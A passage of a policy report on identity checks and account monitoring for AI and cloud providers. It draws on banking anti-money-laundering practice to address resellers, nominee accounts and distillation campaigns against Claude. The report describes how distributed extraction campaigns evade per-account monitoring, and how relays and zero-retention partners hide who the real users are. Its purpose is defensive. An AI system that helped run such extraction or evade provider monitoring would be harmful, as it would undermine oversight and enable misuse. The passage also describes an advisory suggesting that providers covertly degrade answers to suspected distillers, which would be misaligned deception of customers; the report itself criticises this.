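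These studies show that customers can't tell which model a relay is giving them, just as the provider can't tell who the relay's customers are. Some people who pay for Claude are getting another model, and their requests never reach Anthropic, so a relay's customer list would overstate how many people use Claude through it. A seller that swaps models or misreports use is also a poor source of information about who its customers are.

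### 10,867 relays or 80,000?

The security firm Team Cymru confirmed 10,867 relays in eight days of scanning data, and its count later passed 80,000. Markovic's article gives the later figure in its headline and the earlier one in its summary. The details the firm published, such as which software the relays ran, describe only the first 10,867. The increase may reflect a longer search as well as growth in the trade.

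A relay is a server, so neither number is a count of accounts, resellers or customers. One reseller can run many relays, and Qian mentions Chinese developers who built their own relays to keep their data private. But some of the trade is plainly commercial. The project page for the most common relay program lists 26 business sponsors, including 15 that sell access to models and two that sell accounts.

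Team Cymru also examined the traffic and found that seventeen relays sent data directly to Anthropic's API, uploading about 81 gigabytes and downloading about 1.4. The researchers thought this could fit large-scale automated querying, but they could not read the requests and did not claim to have found distillation. Ordinary coding software produces a similar imbalance because it resends the earlier conversation and the relevant code with each new request.

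Payment records may be the best source of customers' names. Chainalysis' *How Chinese AI Proxy Services Gain Access to U.S. Models* (2026) surveyed 100 of these services and found that 40% accepted cryptocurrency, mostly stablecoins, which are designed to track a currency such as the dollar. Customers can also pay through WeChat and Alipay, which must verify their users' identities under Chinese law. The names of many actual users are therefore on file in China, where an American provider cannot ask for them. Chainalysis sells tools for tracing cryptocurrency, so it has a commercial interest in the subject. Its paper also says that the US government bars people in China from using Claude and ChatGPT, but the general ban comes from the companies' own policies.

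### How far to trust the accusations

The independent studies establish that a large resale market exists, but not that Alibaba or DeepSeek used it to train models. The public evidence for that claim comes almost entirely from American AI companies and the US government.

Anthropic competes with the laboratories it accuses and campaigns for tighter export controls. It sent the Alibaba letter to senators shortly before a hearing on AI. *Anthropic claims 3 Chinese companies ripped it off* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that critics of the February accusations pointed out that Anthropic had itself been accused of overreaching when it collected data, for example by scraping Reddit. The article also notes that the company agreed in 2025 to pay $1.5 billion to settle a case over books it allegedly downloaded from pirate libraries. That history is a fair reason to question the company's indignation,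 but it is irrelevant to whether the accounts existed.

Anthropic also had a reason not to exaggerate, because it was planning to go public and had little to gain from announcing that competitors had copied its main product. Osmonbekov (2026), in *Anthropic’s Alibaba fight raises a trillion-dollar question for IPO*, asked what the dispute meant for that plan, since investors would want to know how well the company could protect its lead.

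Anthropic gives specific grounds for the February attributions, including internet addresses, request metadata that matched the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff, and timing that fitted MiniMax's product plans. Other companies had seen some of the same activity, but Anthropic holds the underlying records and outsiders cannot check them. The advisory adds weight only if the agencies used their own intelligence rather than relying on what the companies told them. A lawsuit would let the accused companies challenge the records, but Anthropic had announced none when Lichtenberg wrote.

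Based on the evidence so far, several Chinese laboratories probably trained models on Claude's answers, but it is much less certain how many exchanges each collected or how much their models improved. Many of a relay's other customers are clearly using it for other purposes. Zhang and colleagues do not consider a researcher's use of a shadow API misconduct in itself, given the cost of official access and the regional bans. They object that a paper may report results for one model when the API actually ran another.

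### What banks do about other banks' customers

Banks have long handled payments for customers they never meet. A bank in Kenya that wants to send dollars usually keeps an account, called a correspondent account, at a bank in New York and sends its customers' payments through that account. The New York bank is in much the same position as an AI provider that sells through a reseller.

International standards require the New York bank to understand the Kenyan bank's business and judge whether its controls are good enough, but generally not to check each of the Kenyan bank's customers. For payable-through accounts, which the Kenyan bank's customers can use directly, the New York bank must also be satisfied that the Kenyan bank has checked those customers and can supply information about them on request. Resold access to an AI model resembles a payable-through account, because the reseller's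 customer decides what the model does.

| Rule for banks | Possible rule for resellers | What it would add |
|---|---|---|
| Examine the foreign bank's ownership and controls | Examine the reseller's ownership and customer checks | May expose a front company such as MiniMax's |
| No accounts for shell banks, which have no real office | No resale by businesses that cannot prove where and what they are | Excludes anonymous sellers |
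| The sender's details travel with larger payments | A customer number travels with each request | Lets the provider tell customers apart |
| Supply customer information on request | Name the customer within a fixed time | Connects a dangerous request to a name |
| Find out whether other banks use the account | Disclose any further resale | Reveals a relay among the customers |
| Close the account if the foreign bank defies a US subpoena | Cut off a reseller that does not answer | Gives the other duties some force |

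The customer number would probably do the most good for the least intrusion. Suppose a lawful reseller has 5,000 customers. One is secretly a relay that sends 40,000 requests a day, and the others send 40 each. Without customer numbers, the provider can't separate the roughly 240,000 requests a day that arrive under the reseller's name. If each customer has a number, the provider can see that customer 312 sends a thousand times as many requests as each of the others. That customer might be a large company, so the provider asks the reseller who it is. If the answer is unsatisfactory, the provider can have that customer removed without cutting off the other 4,999.

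Using numbers also addresses resellers' commercial objection to handing their customer lists to a provider that could then sell to those customers directly. The reseller keeps the names and discloses one only when there is a reason. But a customer banned by one reseller can get a new number from another. To catch that, resellers would need a shared way to recognise the same person, which would bring back some of the privacy risk.

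Duties on lawful resellers would have helped in another of Anthropic's biology cases. A platform for life scientists in unsupported countries reached Claude partly through a service with zero data retention, meaning that nobody stores the requests. One of the platform's users was a researcher planning to make the chikungunya virus more transmissible. Anthropic banned the associated accounts in May 2026, but the operator was back within days and its users continued to reach Claude through partners with zero data retention. Unlike a bank, which at least keeps a record of each payment, the provider had neither the users' names nor a record of their requests. A partner that wants zero data retention could reasonably be required to identify its customers more thoroughly than one whose requests the provider can review later.

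Cloud platforms that sell other companies' models should have the same duties. When a network spreads its requests across several platforms, each platform knows whom it bills and the developer can recognize distillation, but neither can connect the accounts alone.

None of this binds the sellers in Haidian. Correspondent-banking rules work because a foreign bank has a licence and a dollar account to lose. An unauthorised relay has neither, and it looks to the provider like a few hundred separate customers. Uren (2026), in *America Won't Beat the Distillation Ecosystem*, expects the market to adjust to anything short of an outright ban because there is so much money in it. Uren sees more promise in acting against named companies such as Alibaba, which has shareholders and operations in the United States. Feldman is more hopeful that the US government can act against the resellers.

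A lawful reseller could also follow every rule in the table and still sell its customers' transcripts. Correspondent banking offers no precedent for this, because buying records of someone's payments doesn't let a company build a competing bank. The contract would have to forbid the sale of transcripts, and the provider would need a way to check, such as sending distinctive test requests through the reseller and looking for the answers in datasets offered for sale.

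## Looking for nominees in account activity

Once a nominee has passed the identity check, the provider has learned all it can from documents, but it has not yet seen how the organiser uses the account. The organiser is paying the nominee because he wants computing or a model's answers. To get them, he has to send programs or requests from a particular machine at a particular time, and use someone's money to pay for them. Lenders likewise learn a lot about a straw buyer from who lives in the house after the sale.

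A provider can monitor an account continuously, while a lender has to send someone to the home to check who lives there. But the lender knows roughly what to expect, which is one household. Ordinary use of an AI account ranges from one question a week to software that sends requests all night, so unusual activity is harder to recognize.

### Red flags for accounts

Many of the warning signs that FFIEC lists for mortgages have a counterpart in computing and model accounts.

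| In a mortgage file | On an account | Possible innocent explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Income that does not fit the job | Use out of proportion to the stated business, such as a two-person design studio renting 300 chips | The studio has won a large contract |
| A "gift" that covers the deposit | An unrelated person or company pays the bills | A parent, employer or research grant is paying |
| Businesses in the deal that share an address | Many accounts share a device, a card or an internet address | The users work in one university laboratory |
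| A newly formed company | A new account runs at its limit from the first day | A company has moved from another provider with its work ready to run |
| Someone else signing for the borrower | Logins come from a country where the holder does not live | The holder is travelling |

An account's age offers limited reassurance. FFIEC notes that some businesses sell established shell companies, which make the buyer's business look older than it is. An old account with a clean history can also be transferred to someone else, so a provider should compare an account's current activity with both its past activity and that of other customers.

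The September 2026 advisory from NSA, CISA and FBI, issued after the distillation campaigns, recommends that model companies monitor "subscription-to-usage ratios", new accounts that go straight to maximum use, and traffic on the scale of a large enterprise. A company could calculate such a ratio by pricing an account's use at the pay-per-request rate and dividing by the subscription fee. If a typical customer on a $200 monthly plan makes requests that would cost $300 at that rate, the ratio is 1.5. A reseller's account on the same plan might make requests worth $6,000, a ratio of 30. A single programmer who runs several AI agents at once might also reach 30, so a high ratio does not prove that people are sharing the account. But a company can calculate it easily, without reading the customer's prompts.

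*US Agencies Warn Chinese AI Firms Are Extracting Advanced AI Models* (Paganini, 2026) lists other signs from the advisory, including logins to one account from many internet addresses and round-the-clock use without the pauses a person would take. Paganini warns that a company with many busy developers could set off false alarms.

### Why most flags can be wrong

Suppose a provider has 1,000,000 accounts, of which 1,000 belong to nominees. A test catches 90% of the nominees and wrongly flags 1% of everyone else. It flags 900 nominees and 9,990 honest customers, so the share of flags that are right is

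**900 ÷ (900 + 9,990) ≈ 8%**

The test is fairly accurate, but honest customers outnumber nominees 999 to one, so wrongly flagging even 1% of them affects many people.

The provider can then run a second test on the flagged accounts. If that test catches 90% of nominees and wrongly flags 5% of honest customers, and its errors are independent of the first test's, about 62% of the accounts that both tests flag belong to nominees.

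| Accounts | Nominees | Honest customers | Share that are nominees |
|---|---|---|---|
| All accounts | 1,000 | 999,000 | 0.1% |
| Fail the first test | 900 | 9,990 | 8% |
| Fail both, if the tests are independent | 810 | About 500 | 62% |
| Fail both, if half the first test's false alarms also fail the second | 810 | 4,995 | 14% |

Real signals are seldom independent. If one test flags very heavy use and the other flags overnight use, a programmer who leaves an agent running until morning fails both for the same reason. A university laboratory that shares a budget and a computer room will trigger both the shared-card and shared-device flags. The last row shows how much this matters. A provider gains more from a second test that draws on a different kind of evidence, such as whether the account holder can explain the work.

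The results also depend on how many nominees there are, which a provider can't know in advance. With 10,000 nominees instead of 1,000, about 48% of the first test's flags would be correct. Each extra test also misses some nominees. Of the original 1,000, the first test misses 100, and the two together miss 190.

### Linking accounts to each other

An organiser with many nominees may leave evidence that appears only when accounts are compared. To look for it, a provider can draw a graph in which each account is a point and a line joins any two accounts that share something, such as a phone number, a payment card or a device. A shared bank card deserves more weight than a shared campus network, which thousands of strangers may use.

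*Graph-based Fake Account Detection* (2025), a survey, describes a system called Ianus that looks for fake accounts when people register. It scores each pair of accounts on how likely they are to belong to the same group of fakes, using shared details and oddities such as late-night sign-ups or a location that doesn't match. Fake accounts tend to form dense clusters, while real ones have few links.

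Nominee accounts may show no links to one another at registration. If an organiser recruits ten students, each may sign up at home with her own laptop, phone and passport. The links would appear later, when one office starts sending work through all ten accounts. A provider looking for nominees therefore has to keep updating its graph of linked accounts with data on how they are used. Linking accounts still won't expose an organiser who has only one nominee, because there is no other account to link to.

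### How well this works in banks

Banks have tested linking on money mules, who are often nominees for whoever owns the money that passes through their accounts. *Money-Mule Detection as a Relational Learning Problem* (Ahmad and Deodhar, 2026) used five years of Indian retail banking records, covering 94,063 accounts that investigators had labelled as mules (about 2.6%) or not. The study joined accounts in a graph through shared addresses, postcodes, branches and the people or businesses they paid. A model scored each account using information from up to three steps away in the graph. For each mule, the researchers used only data recorded up to the day before the investigation concluded, so that the model could not learn from the bank's response.

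They tested the model on 14,110 accounts that were not in its training data. It caught 337 of 373 mules and wrongly flagged 68 of the 13,737 other accounts, a false-alarm rate of 0.5%. About 83% of the accounts it flagged were mules. One standard method, which used each account's own details and payment totals but no links, caught 222 mules and wrongly flagged 58 other accounts.

The links helped mainly with the less obvious mules. Of the 100 accounts that each method ranked as most suspicious, the graph model correctly identified 92 mules, while another method that didn't use links correctly identified 99. A team that can investigate only 100 accounts might therefore do just as well without a graph.

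A provider should not expect 83% of its own flags to be right. If only 0.1% of accounts were mules, as in the example of a million accounts, about 15% of flags would be right at the same error rates. Ahmad and Deodhar also point out that mules whom investigators missed are labelled innocent in the data, which teaches the model that such accounts are normal. Innocent accounts had no investigation date, so the researchers had to choose a date on which to score each one, and the model could have picked up some pattern in those choices.

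Results from a working bank avoid some of these problems. *Detection, Attribution, Narration* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system at OCBC, a Singapore bank, that scores 20,000 to 30,000 cases a week, of which analysts have time to review about 100. Over four weeks in December 2025, analysts confirmed that 89% of the cases the system chose were mules, compared with 61% under the bank's older rules. This shows that the system uses the analysts' time well, but not how many mules were among the thousands of cases they never opened.

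The OCBC model used 280 features of each customer, and age was the most influential. It flagged older customers disproportionately, which the researchers thought might reflect their greater vulnerability to recruiters. Such a flag may identify someone an organiser has exploited, but it may also treat honest older customers unfairly. Human analysts make the final decision.

### Finding groups of model accounts

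Model providers can also compare the prompts that different accounts send. Anthropic's example is a prompt telling Claude to act as an expert data analyst and show its reasoning. One such request is unremarkable, but tens of thousands of variations from hundreds of coordinated accounts look like an attempt to collect training data. In the DeepSeek campaign, the accounts also shared payment methods and sent synchronised traffic.

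In *The Limits of Query Monitoring against Distributed Model Extraction*, Khilar (2026) tested how much a provider could learn from the questions alone. The study used real chatbot conversations, treated each internet address as an account, and added 50 accounts that secretly worked together. None of the 50 was busier than an ordinary user. Methods that judged each account separately caught almost nothing. A method that looked for groups caught simple campaigns in 86 to 100% of the weeks tested, with false alarms in about 2%.

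The conditions were favourable because the 50 accounts made up 14 to 50% of all accounts in each test. When the share was 2.5% or less, no method both caught campaigns reliably and kept false alarms low. Group monitoring did much better when it was given some of the accounts to start with. With 30% of a campaign's accounts, it could identify nearly all of the campaign's accounts, though with settings that a real provider would not know in advance. This suggests that a provider should use a confirmed nominee to find others, rather than simply close that account.

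Legitimate use can also look coordinated. A homework deadline sends hundreds of students to the same problems, and a customer who tests a model from ten accounts looks much like a distiller. Timing can mislead in the same way. Khilar (2026) notes in *Fingerprinting the Dispatchers behind Distributed Model Extraction* that a company spreading one queue of jobs over several of its own keys looks exactly like a campaign. Timing can show that accounts share machinery, but "not why" they share it.

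Anthropic's own results are more encouraging. Its *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) reports that new methods have cut the data distillers collect by around 90 to 99%. The company calls the evidence early, and a provider can't easily count what undetected campaigns collect. Radar Digital's *Anthropic reduces extraction of Claude's reasoning by up to 100 times* (2026) reports that the classifiers wrongly flag fewer than 0.1% of cases, and that customers may have to pay for legitimate requests that the system blocks. If that rate applied to accounts, a provider with a million honest customers could wrongly flag up to 1,000 of them.

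### What a provider can and cannot see

Cloud providers can learn about a customer's activity without opening the customer's files by using records they already keep for billing and maintenance. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, lists such records, including chip-hours, chip type, power draw and network traffic. Researchers have used measurements like these to recognise AI training with 95% accuracy across ten kinds of model, but in cooperative conditions. Ansari says nobody has systematically tested the method against customers who disguise their work.

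These records can contradict a cover story. If a student says her account is for weekly statistics homework but the records show a month of continuous AI training, the provider can ask her about the mismatch. The records do not show who will receive the trained model. Recognising AI training also would not settle whether the Chinese shopping site from the earlier example was training a recommender system, which the November rule exempts, or a language model.

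Reading the requests that customers send to a model is much more intrusive than checking billing and login records. Ansari notes in *Beyond Training* (2026) that monitoring each request affects users' privacy in a way that monitoring a training run does not. A hospital's prompts may contain patients' records, and a law firm's may contain its clients' secrets. Software can also generate requests far faster than staff could read them. A provider could reasonably start with billing and login records, let software scan requests where the contract allows it, and have a person read them only for a specific reason. The provider should also log who read which requests.

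Under a zero-retention contract, a filter may still stop a dangerous request as it arrives, but nobody can later compare that request with last month's or with those from other accounts. The expert-analyst prompts would be hard to recognise as a campaign because each looks harmless alone. The provider normally still knows how many requests it billed, when they came and who paid, so it has to rely mostly on those facts.

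An organiser who splits a job among several providers looks like a medium-sized customer to each. *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (2026) points out that comparing records would expose this only if each provider can reliably recognise the work on its own chips. Meanwhile, a provider can ask a large customer whether the same project uses computing from anyone else. Many honest customers will say yes, because they use several providers to get a better price or to have a backup.

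### From a question to closure

When 8% of flags are right, closing every flagged account would shut out about 11 honest customers for each nominee. That would be worthwhile only if stopping one nominee prevented more than 11 times the harm of one wrongful closure. Answering a question takes an honest customer a few minutes, so the provider can justify asking one on much weaker evidence.

| Response | When it makes sense | Burden on an honest customer |
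|---|---|---|
| A question | There are one or two weak flags | A few minutes |
| A fresh check | The answer is vague or conflicts with the records | Documents or a call |
| A lower limit | Doubts remain, and the possible harm grows with use | Slower work |
| Suspension | The evidence is strong, or the possible harm is severe | Work stops until the review |
| Closure | The provider has confirmed a serious breach, or the holder will not answer after fair notice | Loss of the account |

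The provider should ask the account holder about the work. Someone who ran a large job last Tuesday can usually say what it was for and who received the results, while a nominee has to ask the organiser or make something up. The provider can compare the answer with its records. Any new check should address whatever was unconvincing, and asking for another selfie would rarely do that.

Some cases can be settled by waiting. OCBC's analysts said they could place alerts with small transactions under observation, typically for a few weeks, because flagged accounts often showed clearer signs of wrongdoing in that time. During the wait, a lower limit works well against a large training run or mass copying of answers. It does little against someone who needs only a few dangerous answers, so a provider that sees a request for help with a pathogen may have to suspend the account before asking questions.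 Suspending a cloud customer should freeze the stored work without deleting it, to protect both an honest customer's project and the evidence.

The US agencies also advise providers to alter answers for suspected distillers without the customer noticing. According to CyberInsider, providers would reduce the depth of the model's reasoning or send requests to a weaker model when they are highly confident of distillation. The advantage is that a distiller who doesn't know the answers are worse may train on them. But an honest customer who doesn't know this has no reason to appeal and may rely on the answers in medical research or software. At 62% certainty, nearly four in ten of the affected accounts would belong to honest customers. A provider should therefore require much stronger evidence for this than for an open suspension, and have a person review each case soon afterwards.

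### What a fair appeal needs

The provider should tell customers which conduct caused its decision so that they can respond. For example, it could say that their use was far above what they had described, or that the card they used also paid for 60 other accounts. It need not reveal the exact thresholds. Customers should then be able to give evidence on that point, such as a contract that explains the heavy use or a letter from the university that owns the card.

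Someone who did not make the original decision should review the evidence within a stated time and have the power to reverse that decision. If the reviewer finds that a link was innocent, the provider should also reconsider the other accounts it restricted because of that link. Otherwise, one mistaken assumption about a shared dormitory connection could leave dozens of students suspended even after one of them has won her appeal.

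Some people will admit that they opened the account for someone else. The provider should close the organiser's access, but a student whom he misled may need help protecting her identity. She may also be the only person who can tell the provider who recruited her, and a lifetime ban would give her little reason to do so.

Appeal figures do not measure how often a provider closes accounts by mistake. The figures in Anthropic's *Transparency Hub* for the second half of 2025 imply that about 3% of appeals succeeded. But some people with good cases may never have appealed, and reviewers may have wrongly rejected others who did. To measure mistaken closures, a provider could have independent staff investigate a random sample of closed accounts, including those whose holders did not appeal.

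Missed nominees are much harder to count. In the example of a million accounts, the first test leaves 989,110 accounts unflagged, and 100 of these, or about one in 9,900, are nominees. A random audit of 1,000 unflagged accounts would probably find no nominees.

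## Liability, reporting and the cost of stricter checks

Some nominees will get past both the identity check and the monitoring. If someone then uses the account to cause harm, the law could hold the nominee, the provider or the actual user liable. Nominees and hidden users abroad can rarely pay for the damage, so the choice matters mainly because it affects what each party does beforehand.

### Penalties for the nominee

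A rule could require large customers to sign a statement naming who will use the account and who will receive the results, and make it an offence to lie. The United States already does this with guns. A buyer at a licensed dealer signs a form confirming that he is the actual buyer. In *Abramski v. United States* (2014), the Supreme Court upheld the conviction of a man who signed the form when he was buying a pistol for his uncle, even though the uncle could lawfully own one. A similar cloud rule would cover a nominee even if the actual user were harmless.

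The form has not stopped people from buying guns for others. *Following the Gun* (2000) found such purchases in almost half of the federal firearms agency's trafficking investigations. Prosecutions for lying on the form are rare. *Few Individuals Denied Firearms Purchases Are Prosecuted* (Government Accountability Office, 2018) counted 112,090 people who failed the federal background check in 2017, and 12 federal prosecutions. Some of those people had made honest mistakes, and most were buying for themselves, but anyone thinking of lying on the form can see that prosecution is unlikely.

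Suppose an organiser offers a student $60 to open an account, and she would face a $10,000 fine if caught. If she thinks the chance of being caught is one in 10,000, the fine has an expected cost of $1. Raising the fine to $100,000 makes the expected cost $10, so she still gains by accepting. If the chance of being caught rises to 1% instead, the original fine has an expected cost of $100 and the offer is no longer worth taking. In research on crime, *Deterrence in the Twenty-First Century* (Nagin, 2013) similarly concluded that the certainty of being caught deters people much more than the severity of the punishment.

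Money mules seem to fit this pattern. In a 2023 campaign coordinated by Europol, police identified 10,759 mules and 474 recruiters and arrested 1,013 people. Most of the identified mules were therefore not arrested. Police identified about 23 mules for each recruiter, so arresting a recruiter probably disrupts more than arresting a mule. Banks and police also run warning campaigns, but there is little good evidence on how many people these campaigns deter.

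A warning about penalties should at least help with recruits who see nothing wrong in the arrangement, since a penalty cannot deter people who have never heard of it. A warning would have made little difference to Vong, who lent his identity to a man in China for three years, and an American penalty would do little to deter an Uzbek builder in Moscow.

The threat of prison, like a lifetime ban, can also keep nominees quiet. A rule could spare nominees who come forward before anyone asks and identify the organiser. The Senate went further for chip smuggling in May 2026, when it passed the Stop Stealing our Chips Act, which would reward whistleblowers whose information leads to a penalty.

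Leniency makes a large pool riskier to run. If each of 100 nominees has a 2% chance of reporting the organiser, the chance that at least one does is

**1 − 0.98¹⁰⁰ ≈ 87%**

An organiser with one nominee faces only the 2%.

### Liability for the provider

A provider can pay a large judgment and can change its procedures, so threatening it with liability is more likely to have an effect. The threat also gives the provider a financial reason to prevent other people's losses.

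In October 2024 TD Bank pleaded guilty in the United States and agreed to pay about $3 billion in penalties. According to the Justice Department, one network moved more than $470 million through the bank by depositing large amounts of cash in nominee accounts, and gave employees gift cards worth more than $57,000. From 2018 to 2024 the bank's automated system did not monitor 92% of its transactions by volume. TD was penalized because it ignored obvious red flags and kept a monitoring system it knew was inadequate, not because a nominee had deceived it.

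A rule for AI could copy this standard, but one that punished only ignored red flags would reward providers that never looked for any. Suppose a provider runs the test from the earlier example of a million accounts and gets 10,890 flags. Its staff review the worst 2,000, and one of the other 8,890 accounts is later used in an attack. That provider would be liable, but one that ran no test would not be, because it had no flags to ignore. Export law partly addresses this by treating deliberate avoidance of the facts as knowledge. A cloud or AI rule should also require a minimum amount of monitoring and protect providers that review their flags in a sensible order.

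Under strict liability, a provider pays for any harm done through a nominee account, however careful the provider was. This avoids arguments about what the provider should have noticed. But providers would pay most where nominees are hardest to detect, and they might respond by refusing whole groups of customers. A duty of care is the better choice for most accounts. Strict liability is easier to defend for a few very dangerous capabilities, which a provider can choose to sell only to organisations it knows well.

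Large fines can also produce too many reports, as Takáts (2011) modelled in *A Theory of "Crying Wolf"*. Suppose a report costs a bank $100 and failing to report a criminal costs it $1 million. The bank should then report any customer with more than a 0.01% chance of being a criminal, and at that threshold 9,999 of 10,000 reports would concern innocent people. The authorities would get more reports but find it harder to tell which ones mattered. Takáts suggested lowering fines and charging banks a fee for each report, so that they would send only those they took seriously.

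### Penalties for the actual user

The November 2026 rule is applied through whoever supplies the chips or runs the data centre, but the Remote Access Security Act would let the Commerce Department control remote use directly, with licences and penalties. The House passed the bill by 369 votes to 22 on 12 January, according to *House Passes Remote Access Security Act* (2026). An earlier version passed the House in 2024 but did not pass the Senate.

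The penalty has to be large if the chance of being caught is small. If a laboratory gains $10 million from a hidden training run and has a 5% chance of being caught, only a penalty above $200 million would make the run unprofitable. A company with American shareholders, suppliers or customers could lose that much through sanctions. A small laboratory with none of these could ignore the threat and start again under a new name.

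| Who pays | What the rule would punish | Whom it should deter | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nominee | A false signed statement about the user | Casual or misled nominees within reach of the law | The chance of being caught is small, and nominees have little money |
| Provider | Weak monitoring or ignored red flags | Companies that profit by not looking | It may refuse or report innocent customers |
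| Actual user | Use without a licence, or through a nominee | Large organisations with something to lose | Investigators have to find the user first |

Investigators usually identify the actual user through the provider's records and the nominee's evidence, so the provider should bear the main burden, and nominees who cooperate should be treated leniently. The heaviest penalties should be reserved for organisers and actual users, even though few of them will be caught.

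### How banks report suspicions and share them

A US bank that suspects a crime involving $5,000 or more must generally file a suspicious activity report with FinCEN within 30 days, or 60 if it has no suspect. It doesn't have to prove the crime, and it may not tell the customer about the report. The law protects the bank from being sued for reporting. Without that protection, a wrongly suspected customer might claim damages for defamation or breach of confidence, and the bank's lawyers would advise it not to report.

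Banks may also share information with each other under section 314(b) of the USA PATRIOT Act. Sharing is voluntary, but both banks have to register with FinCEN, and the purpose has to be to identify money laundering or terrorist financing. If a bank sees a student receive $40,000 from a stranger and send it to another bank the same afternoon, the first bank can ask the second where the money went next, and neither is liable to the student for sharing the information. Singapore has gone further and built a platform, COSMIC, on which six large banks have exchanged details of suspicious corporate customers since 2024.

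It is hard to say how useful the reports are. FinCEN received about 4.6 million in the 2023 fiscal year. *Getting to Effectiveness* (Bank Policy Institute, 2018) surveyed 19 institutions, which had reviewed about 16 million alerts in 2017 and filed some 640,000 reports. At the median bank, law enforcement followed up on 4% of reports. The institute represents large US banks and wants lighter rules, and investigators can search the database without telling the bank, so the true rate of use is probably higher. But banks that seldom hear back can't learn which of their suspicions were right.

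*Tracking financial crime through code and law* (El Harras and Salahddine, 2025) reviewed 33 studies of compliance technology and found that false alarms were still a key problem despite automation. It also found that the technology gives banks more of the responsibility for detecting crime, which regulators traditionally oversaw.

### The Cloud Security Act

A cloud provider is in a harder position than a bank when it suspects a customer of misuse. US law generally forbids the provider from giving the government a customer's records or stored files without legal process, except in cases such as emergencies. *Gottheimer, Moolenaar Introduce Bipartisan Bill to Close Loophole* (2026), from Josh Gottheimer's office, argues that this creates a legal risk for companies that want to report suspicious behaviour. The Cloud Security Act would add an exception allowing providers to choose to tell the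 Commerce Department about suspected misuse by customers associated with US adversaries.

The bill's sponsors, Gottheimer and Moolenaar, announced it on 26 June 2026. The official record of the U.S. House of Representatives' *Cloud Security Act* (2026) shows that it was introduced on 30 June and that the House sent it to the Judiciary Committee. It appears to have gone no further and will lapse when this Congress ends on 3 January 2027 unless both chambers pass it.

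Moolenaar said the legislation would "require" cloud platforms to verify their users' identities, but according to his co-sponsor, it only lets them report. An earlier Gottheimer draft from January, the U.S. House of Representatives' *To require know your customer rules for United States cloud computing companies* (2026), would have required providers to verify foreign customers. If a customer was linked to a specified foreign entity, providers would also have had to pass the results to intelligence and cybersecurity agencies. Like the 2024 proposal, the draft would have let an organiser avoid the check by recruiting an American.

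The January draft also required the Commerce Department to report each year what share of cloud customers were specified foreign entities, and what share of those had malicious intent. Those figures would be valuable because nobody knows how common such customers are, but they would leave out everyone whose nominee had not been discovered.

A voluntary scheme removes a provider's legal reason for staying silent, but the provider still has a commercial one, because reporting a customer who pays $1.6 million a month may lose it that customer and brings no direct gain. It is also unclear when a nominee counts as "associated" with an adversary. If three engineers in Ohio rent chips with money from an unknown company, the provider has good reason to be suspicious but may have no evidence of a link to China. A better exception would let providers report when they reasonably suspect that an account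 holder is hiding the actual user, and would limit the first report to billing and login records. Officials could then seek a court order for the customer's files.

### Sharing between AI companies

A pool that loses its accounts at one model company can move to another. The companies could find it faster by comparing payment cards, internet addresses and patterns of use. Suppose Anthropic closes 300 accounts that share 12 payment cards. If Anthropic sent OpenAI coded versions of the card numbers, OpenAI could look for the same cards among its own customers without learning anything about Anthropic's other customers.

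Fear of antitrust law, which bars competitors from colluding, has limited this kind of exchange. Just Security's *Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration* (2026) quotes testimony from Chris Meserole, who runs the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. He said members had been "fairly conservative" even in discussing how to identify distillation, and had not discussed how to counter it. The article was written by people who support a bill on the subject and had advised its sponsors.

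The *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act* (2026), a U.S. Senate bill, would protect companies that share information in good faith about certain AI security risks. A company would have to prove that security was its only purpose, and a company receiving information would need controls to stop its staff from using it for anything else. The protection would not cover price-fixing, dividing up customers or boycotts.

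The ban on boycotts affects how companies can use shared lists of nominees. If each company receives a warning and makes its own enquiries before closing an account, it is hard to call that a boycott. But if they agree to ban anyone that one of them bans, the protection may not apply, and an innocent customer could lose access to every major model because of one company's mistake. The rule would therefore help customers somewhat by pushing companies to check each other's suspicions before acting on them.

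The bill's definition of distillation fits nominees less well. It covers copying by China, Russia, Iran or North Korea, or by an organisation that one of them owns, controls or directs. A private laboratory in Shanghai may not meet that test, and a company looking at a nominee's account usually doesn't yet know who is behind it. The bill refers to the "potential" for such copying, which may be broad enough to cover these cases. *Bipartisan bill would develop federal guidance for distillation attacks* (Johnson, 2026) describes a separate House bill whose definition includes anyone operating under the direction of a company based in those countries. That definition fits nominees much better, but the bill would produce only voluntary standards.

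Lawyers disagree about how much of this cooperation needs legislation. Miller, in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*, argues that companies already have more room to cooperate than the antitrust debate suggests. ProMarket points out that they can ask the Justice Department for its view on a planned collaboration. Just Security counters that an answer often takes months and that guidance from federal agencies would not stop private lawsuits.

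Such lawsuits are a real possibility. In September 2026 a plaintiff accused four companies of illegally agreeing to slow AI development, according to Scripps News' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026). *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao, 2026) calls the industry's request for an exemption a ruse. That concern applies more to agreements to delay products, which the Senate bill would also protect, than to a shared list of stolen cards. Congress could address much of it by passing only the bill's information-sharing part.

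The bill copies a 2015 law that protects companies sharing information about cyberattacks. That law's protections expire on 11 December 2026 unless Congress renews them (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Industry groups urge Congress to renew cyber threat-sharing law through defense authorization*). Companies will be reluctant to build a sharing system that relies on a protection that may disappear. The AI bill seems to have made no progress since July. AIP's bill tracker entry, *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act of 2026* (2026), lists only its introduction in the Senate.

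### What money-laundering rules cost and recover

LexisNexis Risk Solutions, which sells compliance products, estimated that complying with financial-crime rules cost $206 billion worldwide in 2023. Governments recover a tiny fraction of that amount.

| Estimate | Share of criminal money taken | Scope |
|---|---|---|
| UN Office on Drugs and Crime (2011) | Probably about 0.2% | Laundered money worldwide, seized or frozen |
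| Europol (2016) | 1.1% | Criminal proceeds in the EU, finally confiscated |
| Pol (2020) | About 0.1% | Criminal proceeds worldwide, recovered |

Pol's *Anti-money laundering*, the harshest of the three, compares roughly $3 billion recovered each year with $3 trillion in criminal proceeds, and concludes that compliance costs more than a hundred times what governments recover.

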